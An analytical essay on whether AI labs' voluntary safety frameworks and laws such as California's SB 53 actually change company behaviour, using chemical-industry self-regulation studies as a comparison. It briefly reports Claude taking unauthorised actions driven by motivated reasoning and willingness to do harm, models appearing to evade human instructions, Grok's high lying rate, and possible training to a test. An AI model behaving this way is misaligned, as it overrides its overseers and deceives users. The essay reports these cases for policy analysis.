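He had been pushing for the change for about a year, so it was probably not a hasty response to one model's test results. Anthropic also says it could have filled in the blank levels with requirements that were easy to meet, but decided that this would go against the purpose of the policy. Dropping the promise openly was the more honest choice, and Williams and Freund prefer it to leaving in place a promise that the company wouldn't keep.

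Even in the first version, the promise had an exception that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic broadened this exception in the second version, well before it removed the promise. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

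How much restraint the February change removed depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, and Karnofsky doubts that any leading developer would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. If they are right, the promise to pause probably would not have stopped a dangerous model.

But people don't usually spend a year trying to remove a rule that has no effect. Karnofsky doesn't think the pressure the promise put on risk assessments led to unreasonable judgements. Still, the promise may have influenced what Anthropic was willing to conclude about its models more than what it was willing to do with them. A rule with that effect could make a company less safe, and removing it could help.

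### Anthropic's conduct after the change

Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards when it published version 3 of its policy, and it promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if those were more effective and cost about the same. But it kept changing the policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new revisions to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons.

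A goal that Anthropic set in February 2026 is a useful comparison with the classifiers of 2025, because the work was similar but was done without the threat of a pause. The goal was to find jailbreaks for its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. (The programme pays outsiders who report weaknesses.) Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would meet the deadline of 1 January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

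This supports Karnofsky's view that a public goal can push a company to do the work even if missing it brings only embarrassment. He compares such goals to running five kilometres, where he would do better chasing a personal record than a world record. But Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had succeeded. A company that picks goals because they are achievable should achieve many of them, and it might have built the same system without announcing a goal.

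### Weaker promises at other companies

OpenAI loosened its commitments because of competition before Anthropic did. In April 2025, it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The requirement to acknowledge adjustments publicly helps with process tracing because, if OpenAI keeps its word, outsiders will know when it has used the clause.

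Google DeepMind had made a similar change in February 2025, when it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. Google DeepMind's revision came about a year before version 3 of Anthropic's policy, and OpenAI's revision came about ten months before it, so neither can have been a reaction to version 3. The companies may have copied one another, or competition may have pushed them all in the same direction.

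Meta's framework had said that the company would stop developing a model rated "critical". The Future of Life Institute says Meta is also among the companies that have retreated from promises to pause. To learn whether this changed Meta's conduct, a researcher would need to know how Meta rated models it never released, and whether it continued to develop under the new rule any model it had rated "critical" under the old one.

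A company can also keep its framework unchanged and decide that it doesn't apply. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode that spends longer on reasoning. According to Gallagher, it scored 84.6 per cent on a hard test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised to repeat its risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the earlier evaluations still applied because the update ran on the older model, and later added that Google had done more safety tests before the launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this new model when it launched.

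The clearest failure was at xAI. In August 2025, it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, but we can be fairly confident that the rule did not control the release. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. xAI may have begun to take the limit seriously, it may have trained the model with this test in mind, or the score may have fallen just below the limit by chance.

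### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

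Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, as Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). It paused the general release of new frontier models as well, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

The framework probably didn't require any of this. In his announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's steps "voluntary and unilateral" and hopes to formalise them over time. He also says the company had recently decided to require a higher standard than it then met, which suggests the standard wasn't already in the policy. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Williams and Freund found it unclear whether the company would pause under version 3.0 even if it couldn't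 meet its remaining commitments.

The policy may still have contributed indirectly, because it had required Anthropic to publish goals for security and alignment and report on its progress. An internal memo citing one of those goals as the reason for the delay would be good evidence of this. Amodei gave a different explanation in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up.

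The summer's incidents probably mattered too, although Amodei said that none of them caused the delay. At the end of August, Anthropic blamed Claude's unauthorised actions on a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company also wanted to improve security and alignment during the delay. The incidents could have changed people's standards without being the immediate reason for a decision three months later.

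Outside pressure is another possible source of restraint. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that pressure on the industry had grown after models appeared to evade human instructions, and that Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November. A newly public company might want to look responsible, but might also hesitate to tell new shareholders that its next product will be late. Commercial motives could therefore explain either a delay or the absence of one, so they don't help much in explaining this one.

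Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already pointed out after the September essay that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. A leader gains if everyone slows down and it keeps its lead. A delay by the leader alone is harder to explain as self-interest, since it gives rivals time to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges the company's record as more mixed, writing that it sometimes gives something up for safety, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into decisions in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

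The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it seems. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone would probably expose such a deception. Records of how Anthropic had planned to use its computers in November and December would show whether the delay changed its plans.

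In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how long the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities, using a model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where he works. The model predicts a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate. The figure is so small partly because research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can presumably start the run in January with better methods than it had in November.

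As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland's group expects that if the company kept doing this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

Days of delay are an incomplete measure of success, because Anthropic wanted the time for security and alignment work. If thieves would have stolen the next model's weights under November's security but can't under January's, the delay will have been very valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later.

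The most important fact for judging frameworks is that the delay happened after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. The company slowed down without the promise, so some of the restraint that we might attribute to a framework would probably have happened anyway. If the promise had still been in force, many people would have taken the delay as proof that it worked. They would have seen Anthropic keeping its word while a rival without a framework raced ahead, as defenders of frameworks would predict.

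The delay also makes Karnofsky's view of unilateral pauses look slightly too pessimistic, since a leading developer did slow down on its own, though perhaps not by enough to count as significant. This doesn't mean that Anthropic would have paused for years under the old rules, because a six-week delay at a time it chose is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended halt triggered by a test result.

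### Facts that would separate critics from defenders

Critics see a pattern of companies dropping promises as soon as they interfere with a product. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns, so even a well-meaning company would discard such a policy once it became inconvenient. Their prediction deserves more weight than an explanation made up after the event. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, later gave *Time* magazine much the same reason for the change, saying that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

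Defenders cite the classifiers as evidence that the early rules made a growing company treat safety work as a condition of launching a product. They say the later revisions kept that work and removed requirements that a single company could never meet.

Both are plausible because they are mostly about different rules. Anthropic could realistically meet the ASL-3 standard, and there is fairly good testimony that the standard changed what the company built. The rules for higher levels could have stopped the company for years, and Anthropic removed them before they applied. There is no good public evidence that a framework has made a company accept a delay that long. OpenAI's slower release of Astra is the closest candidate, but outsiders don't know who wanted what inside the company.

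Anthropic's plans from before September 2023 would help test the defenders' account. If engineers were already planning equally strong filters for biology, the policy deserves little credit for them. If the plans had weaker filters or none, and the budget grew when staff began citing the ASL-3 standard, the policy deserves a good deal of credit. It would also help to know whether anybody proposed releasing Opus 4 before the classifiers were ready and, if so, why they were told to wait.

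An investigator could test the critics' account by comparing risk assessments from before and after February 2026. Suppose Anthropic's staff had written in January that a model lacked some dangerous ability. Outside experts could read the same test results without knowing what would follow from their answer. If the experts were consistently more worried than the staff, the threat of a pause was probably distorting the staff's judgement. If the two groups agreed, the old rule was less harmful than Karnofsky feared. Repeating this with assessments from later in 2026 would show whether removing the promise made the staff more candid.

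The next test of Anthropic's restraint is due in January 2027. Amodei said the delay to pretraining was for reaching a higher standard and would last at least six weeks. If Anthropic writes that standard down and waits until an outside reviewer confirms the company has met it, it will have accepted a limit that its published policy didn't impose. If pretraining starts in January whether or not the work is finished, Anthropic will only have changed its schedule.

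## Deadlines and laws that forced labs to publish

Anthropic chose to write a framework in 2023 and later chose to delay its training run. When labs make such choices voluntarily, their existing caution can explain both the choice and the results. A law that also makes careless companies publish frameworks could give researchers a natural experiment.

Among the ten invented labs, only one uncautious lab had a framework. A law that covered all ten would make four more uncautious labs adopt one. If their incidents then fell from 10 a year to 9 and nothing else had changed, a researcher could attribute the drop to the frameworks without measuring any lab's caution. Real rules have been less helpful because they either left companies free to ignore them or mostly covered companies that already had frameworks.

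### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul pledge set the first deadline. Its signatories promised to publish frameworks before the February 2025 summit in France. The deadline probably made some companies publish sooner. Amazon, Cohere, Meta and Microsoft had all been building models without a framework, and each published its first in 2025.

But the pledge carried no penalty. According to METR, only twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025. The table sorts all twenty by their owners' country.

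| Country | Published | Did not publish |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | none | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| Canada | Cohere | none |
| France | none | Mistral AI |

Nine of the eleven American signatories published, compared with three of the nine from other countries. If nationality made no difference, a gap at least this large in the Americans' favour would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

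Company size explains less about who published. Five of the companies that published are among the richest in the world, but so did Magic, a small start-up, and IBM and Samsung didn't publish despite being very large.

Capability separates the groups better, at least at the top. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had the strongest models, and all three had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. None of the eight labs that missed the deadline competed at that level. Inflection AI had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024 and turned to selling AI to businesses. A company in that position has little reason to write a policy about catastrophes, and its models are less likely to cause one. Its position would then explain both its lack of a framework and its lack of serious incidents.

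There is also a little evidence that the companies that kept the promise were already more careful, or at least more open. Wang and colleagues scored companies on their disclosed practices, using evidence collected until just before the deadline. Inflection scored 37 per cent, while the eight graded companies that now have frameworks scored between 43 and 83 per cent.

Comparing Naver with Samsung, and G42 with the Technology Innovation Institute, would hold country constant, but each pair differs in much more than whether it has a framework, because Samsung mainly makes electronics and the institute belongs to a government. Companies had also selected themselves twice, first by signing the pledge and then by keeping it.

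### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, carries a penalty. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (individual computer calculations). A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

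Only large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework has to explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. A company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

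New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds and nearly the same list of contents. It also creates an oversight office that can write further rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. It adds a yearly independent audit and lets the state publish a list of companies that comply, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit requirements start a year later.

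The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A company can show compliance by signing the code of practice and sending its framework to the AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues explain. The European computing threshold is lower than the American ones, and officials can also designate smaller models directly, according to CSIS.

| Law | Who must have a framework | Start of the duty | Maximum fine |
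|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | January 2028 | $1 million, then more for later violations |
| EU AI Act, through the code | Signatories with models above 10^25 operations, or that officials designate | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

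For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million for each violation in California. Even for the smallest company that California's framework rule covers, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A large company that obeys SB 53 probably worries more about its reputation or a court case than about the fine.

### Companies just above and just below a threshold

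In a regression discontinuity design, economists compare companies just above a threshold with companies just below it. Under SB 53, they might compare a lab that had $520 million in revenue last year with one that had $480 million and so wasn't required to have a framework.

SB 53 meets none of the four conditions for comparing labs just above a legal threshold with labs just below it. There must be many labs near the threshold, and they must not be able to choose which side they are on. Most labs below the threshold must also lack a framework, and no other rule can start at the same point.

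Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, and few of those will be close to either threshold. Suppose three labs were just above a threshold and three were just below it. Six labs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every covered lab had a better record than every uncovered one, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

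Companies can also influence which side of the thresholds they fall on. Brookings mentions unnamed critics who worry that companies will keep their models just below the computing threshold or arrange their business to stay under the revenue threshold. Staying under the revenue threshold would be difficult, because the law adds up the revenue of all companies under common control. Turning away customers to avoid a $1 million fine would also make little business sense. Computing power is easier to control, since a company decides roughly how much to use before it starts training.

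Anthropic's models have fallen below the computing threshold more often than outsiders thought. On 4 December 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Much of the work on a modern model happens after pretraining, and SB 53 counts this later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Anthropic's figure includes them too, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, so these models seem to be below the threshold by the law's method of counting.

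Anthropic probably isn't trying to avoid the law either, because a company doing that wouldn't ask for a lower threshold. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and says Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower the threshold to 10^25. He expects this would affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

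Still, differences in efficiency bias the comparison almost as much as evasion would. If skilled labs can build the same model with less computing power, labs just below the threshold will tend to be more skilled than labs just above it. Skilled labs may also be better at building safeguards, which would make the law look useless or even harmful.

Anthropic could be covered by the law even with most of its models below the threshold, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above it. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, points out that McCandlish's statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold. If they are, Anthropic needs a framework, but the law doesn't require that framework to cover the models below the threshold.

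This suggests comparing models within one company. If Fable is above the threshold of 10^26 operations and a smaller Claude model is just below it, the law requires a framework to cover Fable but not the smaller model, though the same staff, with the same attitude to risk, made both. But Anthropic's policy bases its safeguards on what a model can do, so they need not change much at the threshold. The comparison would work better at a company that did only what the law required.

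Outsiders also can't tell which models are near the threshold, because labs usually keep their computing figures secret from competitors. Details have become public piecemeal. In 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 model, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). Public estimates from April 2025 put only two released models above 10^26 operations and about 30 above 10^25. McCandlish says that people have generally overestimated the figures for Claude, so a researcher who relied on such estimates could put models on the wrong side of the threshold.

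The revenue threshold is more promising, because companies know their revenue and rarely try to keep it down. A start-up that trained a very large model with investors' money could still have little revenue. It would then be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not need a framework.

But several other duties start at the same revenue threshold. A large developer must also send summaries of its internal risk assessments to the state, give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. The fines also apply only to large developers. If companies with revenue just above $500 million behave better, the reason could be the framework, the anonymous reporting channel or the fines. The extra disclosure could also make those companies look worse, since more of their problems would become public.

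Lowering the computing threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic suggests, would probably add companies on both sides. It would also make some companies write their first framework, which SB 53 has hardly done.

### Reluctant companies before and after a law

A difference-in-differences analysis can compare reluctant companies with those that already had frameworks, even if no companies are near a threshold. The main difficulty is finding reluctant companies that the law affected.

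California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, similarly described its requirements as turning voluntary agreements into law in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. By the end of that year, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had all published frameworks, so the law could not cause any of them to adopt one.

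The companies without frameworks seem either to have ignored SB 53 or to be outside its scope. When the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence in June 2026, five months after the law took effect, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had no published framework. The law had not led any of the nine companies in the institute's index to adopt its first framework. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so the law should cover it if any of its models is above the computing threshold. But California might find it hard to enforce the law against a Chinese company.

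These laws mostly require what companies already do, partly because legislators dropped some requirements that would have forced companies to do something new. CSIS records that a duty to hire an outside evaluator was added to SB 53 in July 2025 but left out of the final text, and that New York removed a similar duty after fierce opposition. Laws that require little change are easier to pass, but they give researchers little to measure.

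The later state laws don't help much either. A company large enough to be covered by New York's or Illinois's law will almost always be covered by California's too, so it will already have a framework when the other duties begin. The audits in Illinois will be new, but every large developer will have to start them in the same month, so there will be no similar company without an audit for comparison.

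Companies can also act before a law takes effect. Wiener announced the framework requirement on 9 July 2025, and xAI published its final framework that August, more than four months before the requirement took effect. xAI might have been preparing for the law or keeping its Seoul promise late. If the law was the reason, a researcher who used January 2026 as the starting point would count xAI's framework as predating the law and miss the law's effect.

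SB 53 also changed the position of companies that already had frameworks. A broken promise used to be embarrassing, whereas now it can lead to a fine. Suppose a law makes all five of the invented non-adopters write frameworks, and their average falls from 8.8 incidents to 7.8. The threat of fines also makes the original adopters follow their own rules more closely, and their average falls from 4.2 to 3.7. The calculation is

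(7.8 − 8.8) − (3.7 − 4.2) = −0.5

The law prevented one incident a year at each reluctant lab, but the estimated effect is half an incident because the comparison group improved too. If the law also made the reluctant labs disclose more, their recorded incidents could rise.

Europe may offer a better test, since its lower threshold covers more companies. Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline, has also signed the code. A researcher with access to the AI Office's files could find out when Mistral first supplied a framework and check whether its model testing changed afterward. But Mistral chose to sign the code, and its framework isn't public, so this is a worse test for outsiders than a law requiring Mistral to publish would be.

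### What the first year has shown

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, reviews how California could put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving the government ways to check their claims. In November 2026, more than a year after the law passed, the report still treated some of the most basic questions as choices for California to make, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be. The report supports the law's approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, helped lead the group whose recommendations shaped the law and has since joined Anthropic.

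Researchers studying the effect of frameworks therefore still lack a clear definition of a compulsory framework. If California later decides that a framework needs numerical limits on risk, a company that complied in 2026 with three vague pages and one that complied in 2028 with a detailed plan would count as receiving the same treatment.

Nobody has yet published a systematic count of which companies follow their frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, predicted this problem in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It complained that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. A company could therefore easily skip a promised test unnoticed.

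It can also be hard to tell what would break a framework. Stelling and colleagues call the meaning of a violation legally unclear, and many frameworks say only that the company "may consider" some step. SB 53 could make this worse by encouraging vague promises. A company can be fined for missing a month if it promised to test every model monthly, but it is much safer if it promised only to test "as appropriate". Researchers could check whether the law has had this effect by scoring how firm each company's wording was before and after January 2026.

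The requirement to justify changes is more clearly useful. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without explaining why, which made it hard to distinguish a sensible revision from a retreat. Large developers in California now have to publish a reason for changes, but they don't need anyone's permission to make them. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

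A company can also be subject to SB 53 and still have a serious incident with a model that the law doesn't cover. McCandlish says that relying on the 10^26 threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

From January 2027, California must publish yearly reports on incidents and on what whistleblowers have told the attorney general. The law requires the state to combine and anonymise the information, which protects companies' secrets but prevents anyone from using the reports to compare companies with strong and weak frameworks. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions and consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered. An easily checked definition would help researchers as well as regulators.

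California may go beyond compulsory frameworks before there is much evidence of their effects. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to draft recommendations on compulsory independent checks and on auditors who work inside the labs (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In November, the state released proposals that included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in labs (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). These measures might do more for safety than a published document. But if California introduces monitors soon, researchers will have little time to study compulsory frameworks on their own, because any later improvement could be due to the monitors.

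### Willing and reluctant companies

Even if a law forced many reluctant companies to adopt frameworks, studying its effects would mainly show what frameworks do at those companies. It couldn't show what a framework does at a company that would have had one anyway, because that company has a framework with or without the law.

The effects could easily differ. If a company writes a framework only because it must, nobody there may want to use it to persuade busy colleagues, as Karnofsky says staff did at Anthropic. Its lawyers might draft the document and its engineers never read it. But a company that had never tested its models for dangerous abilities might learn a great deal the first time a law required it to.

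Suppose a framework prevents one incident a year at each willing lab and 0.2 at each reluctant one. A flawless study of the law would find an effect of 0.2. A government could use that number to decide whether to extend the law to more reluctant companies. But anyone who used it to judge Anthropic's voluntary 2023 policy would underestimate the policy's effect by a factor of five.

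## What voluntary safety programmes did in other industries

The laws on AI frameworks are too new, and cover too few companies, to show much about what a framework does. Other industries have run voluntary safety programmes for decades. Some had over a hundred members, while many hundreds of similar companies stayed out. Companies chose whether to join, as AI labs did, but researchers had enough data to try to separate a programme's effect from existing differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't.

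### Screening and constraining

Political scientists who study treaties say that a treaty screens if the states that sign it would have behaved well anyway, and constrains if signing makes them behave better.

States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that they generally kept this promise. Von Stein (2005) replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* by asking whether the promise was the reason. A government whose finance minister dislikes currency controls might accept Article VIII, but might also have left payments unrestricted without it. Adjusting for trade and growth wouldn't remove the resulting bias in estimates of the treaty's effect, because those statistics don't measure the minister's opinions.

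She modelled the decision to sign together with the later behaviour, so that unmeasured traits could affect both. Once she allowed for such traits, signing by itself seemed to do little to constrain a state.

In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accept that selection is a problem but reply that a treaty can both screen and constrain. Similarly, prior caution and frameworks both contributed to the gap between the ten invented labs. Finding a lot of screening therefore doesn't rule out constraint.

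They also object to von Stein's statistics, which rely on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured traits are distributed. When they matched signatories with similar non-signatories before estimating the effect, their result was close to Simmons's original one. But matching only makes states similar in measured traits, and von Stein's argument is about the unmeasured ones. Both sides rely on assumptions about those traits that the data can't confirm.

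The same doubt would apply to AI labs even if every one of them kept every promise in its framework.

### A chemical industry programme with no penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the chemical industry was already falling, and the share with a favourable view dropped from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. At the end of the decade the industry's main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, created the Responsible Care programme. It made all its members adopt the programme, so companies could avoid it only by staying out.

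Responsible Care resembled an AI safety framework in several ways. It had more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution or accidents. Companies chose their own targets, and could use less paper in their offices to meet a requirement to keep reducing waste. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the rules but had never done so.

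The best-known study of the programme is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). King and Lenox had a great advantage over anyone who compares AI labs, because American law has required most chemical plants to report their toxic emissions since 1987. These reports cover both members and non-members, and they begin before the programme did. The study used ten years of reports from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

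They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then predicted how much a plant would emit given its size and line of business. They counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted and clean if it emitted less.

The companies that joined were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than those that didn't. They were also dirtier than others in the same line of business, and they worked in dirtier lines of business. King and Lenox had expected this, because a well-known company loses more when the public turns against the whole industry, and joining gives a dirty company some protection after an accident, when it can say that it was following accepted practice.

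We have mostly assumed that cautious companies volunteer. In the chemical industry, selection probably made the members look worse than the programme deserved.

Members also improved more slowly than non-members after 1990, even after King and Lenox adjusted for size, fame and initial dirtiness. King and Lenox then compared each company with itself over time, which removes the influence of any stable trait. Members still seemed to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This comparison relied only on data from the few companies that joined or left during the period. We can therefore be fairly confident that members improved no faster than other companies, but less confident that the programme slowed them down.

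King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. The yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by 10.8 percentage points, and the rate for members rose by only 1.7. As a difference-in-differences, this is

1.7 − 10.8 = −9.1 percentage points a year

The programme may have failed. King and Lenox suggest that it may instead have led mainly companies outside it to improve, perhaps because campaigners turned their attention to companies without the programme's badge. If so, part of the −9.1 points reflects this spillover, and comparing members with non-members makes the programme look worse than it was.

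The measurements could be biased too. King and Lenox point out that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did. A lab that discloses more incidents can look less safe for the same reason, although here the law at least required every company to report.

### More pollution but fewer accidents

Economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied the programme with a method designed to remove selection. They looked for an instrument, something that makes a company more likely to join but does not otherwise affect the plant under study. For example, if local rules forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care would cost Dow less, because it would have to do some of the work anyway. Those rules would have no direct effect on Dow's plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana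 get cleaner when their owners join for reasons of this kind, the programme is probably the cause.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, analysed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of reductions.

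In an earlier draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which covered fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain why they trust their method more than King and Lenox's. They say King and Lenox's comparison of members with non-members ignored how companies that chose to join might differ from the rest, and their comparison of companies with themselves over time relied on the few that joined or left. King and Lenox also estimated plants' size from the plants' own reports of yearly changes in production. According to the draft, a plant whose output fell by 20 per cent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

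The study's method works only if one plant's troubles don't affect another. If Dow responded to the rules in New Jersey by moving polluting work to Louisiana, pollution in Louisiana would rise for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care, and the estimate would wrongly include that rise in the programme's effect. The size of the increase is also uncertain. In the draft, membership had no clear average effect on pollution relative to plant size, and only some versions of the calculation showed an increase, of 7 to 9 per cent. Neither the draft nor the published study found the reduction that the programme had promised.

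The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

A simple comparison would again have made the programme look bad. The slides for a talk on the study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, give 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year for members and 1.12 for non-members. But the members' plants were probably more dangerous already, so the two economists again used an instrument, this time the share of a company's toxic pollution that came from hazardous air pollutants. The law already required companies to cut these, so a company with a high share could join cheaply and benefit from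 the publicity. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the share has no direct effect on accidents, because cleaning the air that leaves a plant doesn't stop a tank inside it from exploding.

With this instrument, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members with non-members that had similar measured traits, the estimate was 0.66. Members actually had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, so the second estimate implies that they would have had 2.25 without membership, a reduction of roughly 30 per cent.

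The larger estimate is hard to believe in full. It implies that without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate among non-members. It also implies that the programme prevented about 237 accidents, when the whole sample had only 304, about 126 of them at members' plants. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than most researchers use. The instrument could also be invalid if companies with a lot of hazardous air pollution attracted more attention from safety inspectors.

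Still, both methods suggest that accidents fell, and there is a sensible explanation for why pollution didn't. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that preventing accidents is cheap and pays for itself. Senior managers have to take safety seriously and correct mistakes, but workers have good reason to cooperate, and the company saves on insurance and legal claims. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment, and many of the chemicals were unregulated, so companies gained little by emitting less of them. At regional meetings, chief executives of leading companies pressed those who were falling behind. This pressure may be enough to prompt a safety review but too weak to make a company rebuild a production line.

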